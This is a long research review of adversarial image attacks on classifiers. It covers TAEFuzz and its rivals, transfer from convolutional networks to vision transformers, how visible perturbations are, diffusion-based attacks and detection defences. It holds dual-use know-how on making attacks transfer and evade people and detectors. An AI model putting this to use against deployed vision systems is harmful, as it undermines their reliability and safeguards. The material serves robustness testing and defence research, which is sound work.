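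In Wang and colleagues' tests, the usual form of the resizing attack averages 49.6% over 13 models, slightly below variance tuning's 52.7%. A later variant that averages over several resized copies reaches 68.1%. In TAEFuzz's comparison, the resizing attack used only one copy per step, while TAEFuzz used 60 neighbours. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, the resizing attack with 60 copies, which would take about as long as TAEFuzz.

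Ji and colleagues also do not compare against the Gradient Relevance Attack of 2023, which also averages gradients over random neighbours, though they cite it as evidence that neighbours matter. In the 2026 benchmark, it averages 67.9%, about 15 points more than variance tuning. By January 2025, therefore, beating variance tuning, a 2021 method, was no longer enough to show that a new attack was among the best.

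Wang and colleagues make further recommendations:

- Compare an attack with others of its own kind, because attacks of different kinds can usually be combined.
- Use the newest published weights for standard models, which are more robust than the old ones.
- Save the examples as ordinary image files before testing them. An attack works with fractional pixel values, and a file rounds them.
- Report the computing cost.

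TAEFuzz partly meets these standards because it reports its running time and compares the combined versions with each other. The benchmark's result tables don't show how much computation each method used, so a high rank may partly reflect more computation.

The benchmark reviews more than a hundred attacks, but TAEFuzz is not among them, and there seems to be no independent test of it. Its published success rates also can't be placed directly in the benchmark's ranking. Variance tuning fooled Inception-v3 75.1% of the time in Ji and colleagues' tests with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, but 57.3% of the time in the benchmark with ResNet-50, so a ten-point difference between two papers means very little.

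### From convolutional networks to transformers

All ten models in the TAEFuzz study are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. Ji and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

Wang and colleagues made examples on ResNet-50, using the same ε and number of steps as TAEFuzz's untargeted runs, and tested them on both kinds of target. The table shows their results averaged over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four that they class as transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

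| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Patch-wise | 64.0% | 19.8% |
| Variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Maximin flatness (MEF) | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| Random operators (OPS) | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Every attack succeeds less often on the transformers than on the convolutional networks, but the size of the drop varies widely. The patch-wise attack and variance tuning have nearly equal success rates on the convolutional networks. On the transformers, variance tuning succeeds more than twice as often as the patch-wise attack, which does worse than even plain momentum.

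This matters for TAEFuzz because its targeted version takes its update step from the patch-wise attack. Its combined versions also smooth the gradient, which has a similar weakness. In the benchmark, adding smoothing to momentum lowers the ASR on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%, though it raises the ASR on some defended models. But TAEFuzz's neighbours resemble those of variance tuning and the Gradient Relevance Attack, two methods that transfer better to transformers. Its untargeted generator might therefore transfer reasonably well and its targeted version poorly, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

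Using more convolutional surrogates raises success on transformers, but it stays well below success on the surrogates themselves. When Wang and colleagues attacked four surrogates together, the examples fooled those four at least 99.4% of the time. Success on ViT rose from 14.5% with ResNet-50 alone to 32.2%, and on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%. TAEFuzz's near-perfect rates with four surrogates come from targets in the same families as the surrogates, so they may overstate its success on other architectures.

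The transfer gap between convolutional networks and transformers seems to be one-sided. TGR, an attack that reduces extreme gradients inside a transformer, made examples on ViT that fooled four convolutional networks 68.9% of the time on average and three other transformers 68.5%. A transformer may therefore be the safer surrogate when the target's architecture is unknown. The comparison is loose, because TGR is a specialised attack and VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 seem to be easy targets.

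Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) give more support to this idea in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*. They made examples on four transformers and tested them on several kinds of model, including Inception and ResNet models much like TAEFuzz's. To keep the examples from depending on one exact model, they randomly switched off some of each surrogate's attention heads, rescaled its attention scores or mixed its internal features. On convolutional targets, the examples' ASR was on average 15.3 points higher than the best earlier method's.

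Cao and colleagues also found a cleaner way to choose settings, without using the target models. They test each altered surrogate's examples on the other three surrogates, using 4,000 images separate from the 1,000 test images. TAEFuzz could be tuned the same way whenever it has more than one surrogate.

### Reusing a whole test set

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images that fool a target model. It does not measure how many different faults those images expose. Suppose a model has ten types of fault. One set of 1,000 images has an ASR of 90% but exposes only two types, while another set of the same size has an ASR of 30% and exposes seven. A developer would learn much more from the second set.

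Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *GIST*, study this second kind of transfer. They ask when a tester can reuse test sets generated for older models instead of running a generator again on every new one. Their main measure is

fault types that both sets expose / fault types that the model's own set exposes,

where the "own set" is the one that the generator would have produced for the new model. To identify fault types, they group misclassified images by the model's internal features, its wrong answer and the correct label. They checked the groups by retraining models on 85% of one group. For fuzzed images, accuracy on the rest of that group was then between 45% and 100%, while accuracy on the other groups stayed at about 7% to 12%. The groups do seem to represent separate problems.

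A tester who wants to avoid generating the model's own set can't compute this measure, so GIST needs a substitute. It works in two phases:

1. Treat each older model in turn as if it were new. Check whether the test sets of similar models expose more of its fault types, and keep a similarity measure for which this holds.
2. For a model that really is new, compute its similarity to the older ones and reuse the test sets of the closest.

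Each of the six candidate measures compares either two models' internal features or their outputs. The simplest, the difference in accuracy, worked poorly. The two most reliable were PWCCA, which finds matching directions in the two models' features, and a divergence between their predicted probabilities.

Tambon and colleagues tested GIST on CIFAR-10 with five convolutional architectures, each trained ten times from different starting weights. One of their generators, a fuzzer guided by first-order loss (a measure of how much further the loss could rise), made 1,000 images per model. They excluded models with the same architecture as the new model, such as the other VGG-16s when the new model was a VGG-16, because a tester would rarely have a near-copy available. The table gives the share of fault types recovered with fuzzed images. The first column of results shows averages with PWCCA,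 and the other two show medians.

| New model | Set of the most similar model | Sets of the four most similar | Four random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100 | 33.9% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| PreResNet-110 | 36.9% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| PreResNet-20 | 31.1% | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| VGG-19 | 45.9% | 82.8% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 42.5% | 81.1% | 76.9% |

The number of borrowed sets matters far more than which ones a tester picks. One set recovers from a third to under half of the fault types, and four recover most of them. Choosing sets by similarity, whose benefit Tambon and colleagues emphasise, adds at most about four points with four sets, and random choice did marginally better on PreResNet-110.

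Similarity is more useful for choosing a single set, though not always. For four of the five architectures, typically only 6% to 18% of the available sets were better than the one PWCCA chose. For the fifth, PreResNet-20, 62% were better, so a random pick would probably have beaten it. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says choosing by similarity always beats choosing at random.

The measure may also understate the value of a borrowed set, because it leaves out any fault type that the new model's own set would have missed. However, Tambon and colleagues started the fuzzer from the same images for every model, which probably biases the measure in the other direction by making the sets overlap more than they would in practice.

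Choosing a set takes at most about 20 seconds, while generating a new one by fuzzing takes roughly 2,000 to 8,000 seconds. However, GIST's first phase takes almost 10,000 seconds for fault types, so it saves time only when a tester has several new models to check. For a single model, generating a new set is quicker and finds all the fault types that a borrowed set is meant to match.

Ji and colleagues report how often TAEFuzz's images fool unseen models, but not how many types of fault the images expose, which GIST measures and a tester would also want to know. The images come from 1,000 different photographs, so they are unlikely to be near-duplicates, but examples designed to trigger errors that models share could easily concentrate on a few common faults. Applying GIST's grouping to the images that each target model misclassifies would show whether they do.

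## Keeping perturbations unseen and measuring whether they are

Most of the transfer results above use ε = 16, the largest value in most of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. Whether people notice a change of that size depends on where it is in the image. In a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, 16 levels of noise are visible as grain. The same noise is hard to see in foliage or along the edge of a roof, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by 50 levels or more. An L∞ limit allows the same change in both places because it bounds each pixel's change without regard to its neighbours. DeepHunter's validity rule and DeepSearch's refinement have the same weakness.

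Counting changed pixels is also an unreliable way to measure visibility. In the comparison in *GreedyPixel*, the BruSLe attack changed fewer pixels than GreedyPixel did, but its changes were easier to see because of where they were. Researchers therefore also use formulas that account for the surrounding pixels, colour or image content.

### SSIM on four pixels

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. For a patch x and its altered copy x′,

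SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2·cov + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)).

μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two patches, σ² and σ′² their variances, and cov their covariance. The constants c₁ = (0.01 · 255)² ≈ 6.5 and c₂ = (0.03 · 255)² ≈ 58.5 keep the result stable when the other terms are small. Identical patches score 1. An image's score is the average over many overlapping patches.

Take four sky pixels with the values 200, 200, 202 and 202. Their mean is 201 and their variance 1. Adding 8, −8, 8 and −8 gives 208, 192, 210 and 194, which leaves the mean at 201 and the covariance at 1 but raises the variance to 65. The brightness terms cancel, so

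SSIM = (2 + 58.5) / (1 + 65 + 58.5) ≈ 0.49.

The table compares this with two other changes that have the same L∞ norm (8) and the same L2 norm (16).

| Original patch | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| sky: 200, 200, 202, 202 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0.49 |
| edge: 40, 40, 210, 210 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0.996 |
| sky: 200, 200, 202, 202 | +8 on every pixel | 0.999 |

SSIM handles the contrast between sky and edge well. The edge patch has a variance of 7,225, so the noise adds almost nothing to it. But uniform brightening barely changes the score. Many implementations also convert the image to greyscale first, so a colour change that preserves brightness has no effect on the score. TwinFuzz filters out visible changes using SSIM alone, so it could let such changes through.

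SSIM can also overstate how visible a change is. *Anti-I2V* (2026), which alters photographs to protect them from misuse in generated videos, makes its changes in Lab, a colour space modelled on human vision. The paper argues that these changes are less noticeable to people, even though they lower SSIM. Its method has an SSIM of 0.80, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for five alternatives.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) also ignores where the changes lie, because it is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale. It equals 20·log₁₀(255 / RMS change), where RMS is the root mean square over all pixel values. Higher values mean smaller changes, and an RMS change of 10 levels gives about 28 decibels.

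### LPIPS and the CIEDE2000 colour distance

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/(HₗWₗ)) · Σ_{h,w} ‖wₗ ⊙ (qₗ(h,w) − q′ₗ(h,w))‖².

The vector qₗ(h,w) holds the activations of all channels at one position in layer l, rescaled to length 1, and q′ₗ(h,w) is the same vector for the altered image. The weights wₗ scale each channel and come from people's judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The formula averages over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in each layer and adds up the layers, and a result of zero means no measured difference.

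In their survey of attacks on vision systems, Guo and colleagues say that LPIPS matches human perception better than the older formulas do. It responds to changes in texture and shape that a pixel-by-pixel comparison cannot represent. However, adversarial perturbations may distort the network activations that LPIPS compares, and may also distort the VGG-19 features that CAGFuzz compares.

LPIPS values have no natural unit, but *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) provides reference points. Perturbations with ε = 8 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, while saving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The crop also had a worse SSIM score than the attack. Hardly anyone would notice a two-pixel crop without seeing the original, whereas the perturbation was perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images.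 LPIPS and SSIM therefore penalise a slight shift in the picture more than a person would.

*RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, shows how the scores change with the budget:

| ε | LPIPS (mean ± standard deviation) | SSIM (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

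The large standard deviations mean that the same budget distorts some images much more than others. The *RAID* paper does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS score shows only that the measured distortion is low, not that people cannot see it.

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It converts each pixel to lightness, chroma (the strength of the colour) and hue, and computes

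ΔE = √((ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)).

The weights S_L, S_C and S_H and the correction R come from large studies with human observers. They account, for example, for people telling two greys apart more easily than two vivid reds. The smallest difference that people can see between two large patches side by side is a distance of about 1. CIEDE2000 captures the colour changes that greyscale SSIM misses. But it compares each pixel only with its counterpart in the other image, so it gives a colour change the same score in a clear sky as in foliage.

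### Asking people

Observer studies measure visibility directly, but their results depend heavily on the study design. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes two such studies. Its attacks target models that process both images and text, but add the same kind of noise as attacks on classifiers.

In one study, participants labelled 50 images, half of them perturbed, as clean or perturbed. They identified 42% of the perturbed images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. These rates must be compared with the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images labelled perturbed, because participants who also labelled 42% of the clean images perturbed would be guessing. False alarms were more common at ε = 8 than at ε = 16, which suggests that participants were less sure what to look for.

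The other study compared four attacks at ε = 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, all of them perturbed, but were told that exactly half were. Each participant picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and only about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because participants had to pick half the images, the percentages measure only how visible the attacks were relative to one another. They are still good evidence that visibility differs widely between attacks with the same L∞ limit.

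Perturbations are harder to hide when people see each image next to its original. *IAP* (2025), which concerns perturbations confined to a small patch of the image, used 20 such pairs and 28 participants with a background in machine learning. For each pair, participants could choose the left image, the right image, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They found the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for the paper's own method and 94.5% for an older one. Participants forced to choose left or right would score 50% by guessing, so the low figure partly reflects how often they chose "both clean". Forcing a choice would show whether they had noticed differences they were not confident enough to report.

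*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a larger survey of 330 people. Each participant saw ten pictures in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Researchers can use the unaltered versions to count false alarms and the range of budgets to estimate where people start to notice changes. But participants could compare versions of the same picture, so they may have detected smaller changes than they would in a single viewing.

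The most thorough check of the formulas against human judgment is an older study, *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which ran 20 attacks on six datasets and scored the images with 24 measures of similarity or quality. The study then collected more than 30,000 annotations from over 1,500 questionnaire responses. Some of the measures were useful for designing attacks, but a significant gap remained between measured quality and what people could see. A better SSIM or LPIPS score therefore suggests a less visible perturbation, but doesn't replace showing the images to people.

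### TAEFuzz's neighbour-pixel constraint

*TAEFuzz* moves the perturbation away from smooth areas by giving each pixel its own limits. Ji and colleagues base this on earlier evidence that people are much less sensitive to changes at edges. The method has three steps:

1. For each pixel, find the lowest and highest values among the surrounding pixels of the original image.
2. Allow the pixel to move only between those two values, and by no more than ε.
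3. After every gradient step, clip any pixel that has left its range.

The table applies this with ε = 32 to the centre pixel of a flat patch and of a patch that contains an edge.

| Patch | Centre pixel | Values around it | Allowed values | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 201 | 200 to 202 | 200 to 202 | −1 to +1 |
| edge | 60 | 40 to 210 | 40 to 92 | −20 to +32 |

An ordinary limit of ε = 16 would allow changes from −16 to +16 in both the flat patch and the edge pixel. The constraint allows almost no change in the flat patch but lets the edge pixel brighten by twice as much as the ordinary limit would. The ranges come from the original image, so they do not widen as the attack proceeds.

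It is unclear from the description whether the method includes a pixel's own value when it determines that pixel's range. The value should be included. If a single bright star of value 250 has neighbours between 10 and 20, a range based only on the neighbours would force the star to dim by more than the limit of 32, so no value would satisfy both constraints.

The constraint also favours high SSIM scores, because both are based on the assumption that busy areas hide changes. In the edge patch from the SSIM example, moving the two middle pixels 32 levels towards each other gives 40, 72, 178 and 210. The constraint allows this, and SSIM is still 0.96, although a person might see that the edge is softer. A gain in SSIM is therefore weaker evidence that the perturbations are harder to see than a gain in a test with observers would be.

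### What the constraint gains and costs

The table shows the results on ImageNet with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Measure | Generator alone, ε = 16 | With the constraint, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| CIEDE2000, total over the image | 2,362 | 2,121 |
| L1 norm | 11,144 | 7,699 |
| L2 norm | 24.06 | 22.71 |
| ASR on Inception-v4 | 90.4% | 83.7% |
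| ASR on Inc-v3-ens3 (adversarially trained) | 67.6% | 53.9% |
| ASR on IncRes-v2-ens (adversarially trained) | 46.7% | 29.4% |

The L1 norm is easier to interpret as an average per pixel value. A 299 × 299 colour image, the usual input for Inception-v3, has 268,203 values. If the norm uses the 0–1 scale, the average change is

11,144 / 268,203 × 255 ≈ 10.6 levels

without the constraint and 7.3 levels with it. Ji and colleagues state neither the image size nor the scale, but these assumptions fit. At 224 × 224, for example, the unconstrained average would be 18.9 levels, which is impossible under a limit of 16.

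The average change falls by 31%, but the RMS change only drops from 11.8 to 11.2 levels, or 6%. The constraint removes many moderate changes in smooth areas and allows larger ones at edges, and squaring gives the larger ones more weight. The colour distance improves by only 10%. Under the same assumptions it falls from an RMS of about 7.9 per pixel to 7.1, still well above the threshold for large patches, though fine noise is harder to see than a difference between two patches. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of this total, which must be a misprint because the reported values are positive.)

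Ji and colleagues judge image quality by these formulas and a few example pictures, not by observers' ratings, so none of this shows that people would fail to notice the changes.

The two columns also use different values of ε. Ji and colleagues raised the limit to 32 because the constraint leaves an attack so little room in smooth areas. Running the constrained generator at ε = 16 and the unconstrained one at about ε = 11 would have isolated the constraint's effect. At about ε = 11, the unconstrained generator's average change should also be near 7.3 levels. If it still fooled Inception-v4 more than 83.7% of the time, the constraint's only advantage would be where it places the changes.

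The constraint's effect on transfer varies widely. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, the constrained examples transferred slightly better than the unconstrained ones to seven of nine unseen models, probably because of the higher limit. There are no image-quality scores for that surrogate. On Tiny-ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the constraint raised SSIM from 0.57 to 0.83 but cut the ASR on IncRes-v2-ens from 78.1% to 35.3%. Tiny-ImageNet pictures are only 64 pixels wide, and enlarging them makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the allowed ranges are probably narrower.

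In the targeted experiment behind the "46.1% more errors" claim, the constraint reduced the attack success rate by about 25 percentage points, but it also lowered LPIPS from 0.31 to 0.23 and the average change from about 14 levels to 10.

### Whether transfer has to cost visibility

Zhao and colleagues measured image quality for the 23 transfer attacks in their 2022 evaluation, all at ε = 16. They conclude that all of the attacks produce more perceptible perturbations than projected gradient descent. The table shows some of their results, with PSNR converted to the RMS change in levels. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, except for CDA, which trains a generator against a ResNet-152.

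| Attack | ASR on Inception-v3 | RMS change | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 43.6% | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| Random resizing | 69.8% | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| Variance tuning | 67.1% | 11.0 | 0.693 | 0.200 | 51.9 |
| Momentum | 55.8% | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 66.0% | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
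| CDA (trained generator) | 97.8% | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

Some of these attacks improve transfer with little loss of measured imperceptibility. Random resizing raises the transfer rate by 26 percentage points over projected gradient descent and scores about the same on RMS change, SSIM and LPIPS. Momentum, which uses more of each pixel's budget, raises it by 12 points and scores much worse on all three.

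RFA can rank very differently depending on the formula, with the best SSIM of all the attacks but nearly the largest RMS change. Zhao and colleagues explain that RFA's perturbations follow the content of the image, while those of the resizing attack look like noise and disrupt the image's structure.

Random resizing scores worse on FID, but FID normally takes its image features from Inception-v3. An example that transfers to Inception-v3 changes that network's features by design, whether or not people can see the difference. The attacks with the highest success rates on Inception-v3 also tend to have the worst FID, so part of the apparent trade-off between transferability and imperceptibility may come from FID's use of Inception-v3 features.

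In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (October 2026), Dai, Zhang and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a fixed ε. An attack that transfers well can use a smaller budget for the same success rate. For example, *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports that an unnamed traditional attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 5.2% of the time at ε = 4, 15.4% at ε = 8 and 43.4% at ε = 16, with SSIMs of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.60. A stronger attack that reached 43.4% at ε = 8 would probably have an SSIM nearer 0.79 than 0.60.

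Dai and colleagues varied ε from 2 to 32 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The attacks that transferred better also scored better on almost all of their image-quality measures. A tester therefore doesn't have to sacrifice image quality to choose an attack that transfers well, but still has to trade success rate against image quality when choosing ε for that attack. The average success rates include the surrogate as well as seven unseen models, so they don't measure transfer alone.

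They also propose a change to the update step that can be added to most existing attacks. It penalises the largest pixel change, ‖δ‖∞, because they attribute the visible speckle to pixels at the limit. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Take the direction u that the original attack would use.
2. Subtract a correction v from it, take a step and clip the result to the budget.
3. Add the new perturbation, extrapolated slightly, to v.
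4. Shrink v until the sum of its absolute values is within a set limit. This reduces every large entry by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero.
5. Blend the new perturbation and correction with the previous ones.

A pixel that stays at +16 for several steps builds up a positive entry in v, which then pulls the pixel back. Once the limit in step 4 takes effect, the method leaves pixels with small changes alone. When applied to the momentum attack at ε = 16, it cut LPIPS by 31% with a competitive success rate. Across seven attacks, LPIPS fell by 17% on average, and success rates held steady or rose.

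Other work has improved transfer and image quality together. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages several adversarial versions of the same image. The average stays within the L∞ limit if all the versions do, and changes that differ from run to run partly cancel. Averaging lowered the random resizing attack's FID from 95.5 to 70.0 and improved its transfer. In *TAEFuzz*, the three image transformations that improved the generator's transfer also raised SSIM from 0.66 to 0.74 and lowered LPIPS from 0.30 to 0.27. However, the L2 norm and colour distance got slightly worse, so whether quality improved depends on the metric.

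### Diffusion-based and camouflage methods

Some attacks drop the pixel limit and try to keep the picture natural. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, argue that people can easily see L∞-limited noise. Their method, DiffAttack, uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. It encodes a photograph as a compressed representation (a latent) and runs the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards. It then adjusts the partly noised latent over 30 iterations so that the decoded image fools a surrogate. One added loss term draws the diffusion model's attention away from the labelled object, and another preserves the picture's layout.

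When the surrogate was MobileNet-v2, DiffAttack's images reduced the average accuracy of ten other models to 40.5%, against 49.9% for the momentum attack, and had a better FID (62.9 against 76.4). When the surrogate was Inception-v3, they transferred less well than the momentum attack's images (65.4% accuracy against 60.6%) but again had a much better FID. In the same comparison, PerC-AL, an attack that keeps the CIEDE2000 distance small, had an FID of 58.1 with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, almost the same as the 57.8 of the unaltered photographs. Perturbations this small barely transferred, and the other models still classified 87.7% of the images correctly.

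*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) compared newer methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of eleven models under each attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | How it works | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unaltered photographs | 89.4% | 57.8 |
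| S²I-FGSM | pixel changes, transfer | 41.9% | 77.2 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion, transfer | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | diffusion, transfer | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-SG | diffusion, transfer | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | diffusion, transfer | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | diffusion, 720 queries per image | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| the same, guided towards the runner-up class | diffusion, about 725 queries | 6.1% | 67.4 |

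DiffAttack does better than the pixel attack S²I-FGSM on both measures. Among the diffusion attacks that rely on transfer, APA-SG lowers accuracy about 11 points more than ACA, with an FID only 0.4 higher. APA-GC lowers accuracy another 10 points, but its FID is 6.8 higher than APA-SG's and the worst of all the attacks without a pixel limit.

The last two attacks in the table query the target's class scores, so the lower accuracy they cause is not evidence of better transfer. The FID comparison may also favor them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues made a separate set of images for each of the eleven models and averaged the FID over the sets. FID uses features from an Inception-v3 network, and only one set was made to fool an Inception-v3 classifier, so the other sets may have disturbed those features less.

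FID is also a poor measure of imperceptibility for diffusion attacks because it compares whole sets of images rather than each altered photograph with its original. Shuffling the photographs so that each took another's place would not change FID. This matters because guidance towards the runner-up class can add visible features of that class. An image that gains enough of them is no longer an adversarial example, since a person might also give it the new label.

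*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* reports SSIM, which measures how similar each image is to its original. All the examples its latent method generated on ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121 at an SSIM of 0.78, compared with 15.4% for the traditional attack at roughly the same SSIM. That is a large gain on one pair of models, but a perfect success rate makes it especially important to check that people still recognise the original class.

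Adversarial images that stay very close to the original may no longer fool the classifier once their pixel values are rounded. Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tested Latent-HSJA, an attack that uses only labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. As the number of queries allowed rose from 360 to 7,200, FID improved from 67.5 to 60.9, but ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. Many of the images were so close to the boundary that rounding them to 8-bit pixel values restored the correct label. DeepSearch's refined images also stop just past the boundary, so they could fail in the same way.

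Camouflage methods are meant mainly to evade automated checks. *CAA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes images that behave normally until the target system resizes or compresses them. It reports image quality comparable to that of other transfer attacks but worse than that of attacks designed to be imperceptible.

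## Automated detection and defences

Escaping human notice is separate from evading an automated detector. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, calls the first human imperceptibility and the second machine imperceptibility.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, give evidence that being invisible to people and evading automated detection do not imply each other. Their detector measures how easily small changes to the classifier alter an image's label. On CIFAR-10, unaltered photographs that the classifier got wrong scored as more suspicious than correctly classified ones in about 92% of comparisons, even though they contained no perturbation. Larger perturbations were sometimes harder to detect. Images produced by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the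 label, scored as more suspicious than normal ones in 97% of comparisons, compared with 90% for images produced by a single gradient sign step of about 8 levels.

### False alarms and informed attackers

These percentages are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Random guessing scores 50%. A detector in use also needs a threshold above which it flags an image. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

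Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold to flag 2% of clean images and tests on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If such a detector caught 90% of attacks, about 98% of its alarms on that test set would be correct, but only about 4% of its alarms would be correct if one image in 1,000 were adversarial.

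High detection rates can also come with many false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents detectors that catch at least 98.8% of adversarial images on ImageNet, but at an L2 budget of 1.0 the false alarm rate is only guaranteed to stay below 55%. TAEFuzz's perturbations have L2 norms of about 24, far outside the range of that test if both figures use the 0–1 pixel scale.

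Results also depend on whether the attacker knew of the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trains a detector against attacks aimed at the detector, and sets the threshold to reject 5% of clean images. When projected gradient descent targeted the finished detector, 53.8% of the attacks still got through. Without that training, 99.8% did, and AUROC fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, which means the detector nearly always rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

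### Altering the image or inspecting the activations

Many detectors alter the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Dai describes feature squeezing, which compares the model's output before and after reducing the number of colours or smoothing the image. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018) uses random perturbations instead. Both rely on the observation that adversarial images often lie just past a decision boundary, where a small alteration can change the label again.

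Reducing the number of colours in an image removes a perturbation from some pixels and enlarges it in others. If an image keeps only 8 of 256 levels per colour channel, the remaining levels are about 36 apart. When pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 on the original scale disappears in about 78% of pixels and grows to about 36 in the other 22%, so the average change stays the same. In a flat area whose values are all far from a rounding boundary, the perturbation disappears completely.

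Other detectors use the network's internal activations. Some switch off random neurons and measure how much the prediction varies. Others estimate how densely the training images lie around an image's activation vector. The likelihood-based surprise score, which some fuzzers use as a coverage measure, is also a density estimate. A fuzzer that keeps images with high surprise scores may therefore be collecting the images that a density-based detector would flag.

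Detectors that learn from examples may fail on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by training a detector only on projected gradient descent and running it on four other attacks, including the momentum attack. The detector's AUROC remained high, and the evaluation also included attacks designed to target the detector.

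### Model mutation testing

Wang and colleagues leave the image alone and mutate the classifier. They make up to 500 slightly altered copies of the network and keep only those that retain at least 90% of the original accuracy. An image's label change rate is

(number of copies that disagree with the original model) / (number of copies).

With 0.5% of the neurons inverted in a CIFAR-10 network, this rate averaged 5% for normal images, 28% for gradient sign examples and 48% for DeepFool. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the decision boundary. Mutating the network moves the boundary a little, so an image just past it is more likely to end up on the other side.

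The detector runs the copies one at a time and can stop before using all 500, once the evidence for a high or a low label change rate reaches about 19 to 1. The high and low rates are 10% above and 10% below the threshold, which is 5.96% in this example. Each changed label multiplies the evidence for an attack by 1.22, and each unchanged label reduces it by about 1.3%. Fifteen changed labels in a row are enough to flag an image, while clearing an image whose label never changes takes about 230 copies. An image whose label changes on 30% of copies typically needs about 57.

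The table shows the results for four kinds of mutation. Each cell gives the share of adversarial images detected, then the false-alarm rate. The adversarial group includes ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

| Mutation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting neurons | 96.4% / 10.3% | 90.6% / 26.0% |
| Replacing weights with random values | 94.9% / 9.2% | 85.5% / 20.7% |
| Shuffling a neuron's weights | 91.4% / 7.1% | 74.8% / 18.4% |
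| Swapping neurons | 83.9% / 5.3% | 56.6% / 15.4% |

The paper's introduction highlights detection rates of 96.4% and 90.6%. The second looks much less impressive given its false-alarm rate of 26%. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. It was also tested on standard attacks, not ones designed to evade it.

The method is fast only if the copies are made in advance. Making each copy of the CIFAR-10 network by inverting neurons takes about 16 seconds. The method uses 69 copies on average, so making them on demand would take over 18 minutes. Running an image through 69 stored copies takes about 20 milliseconds.

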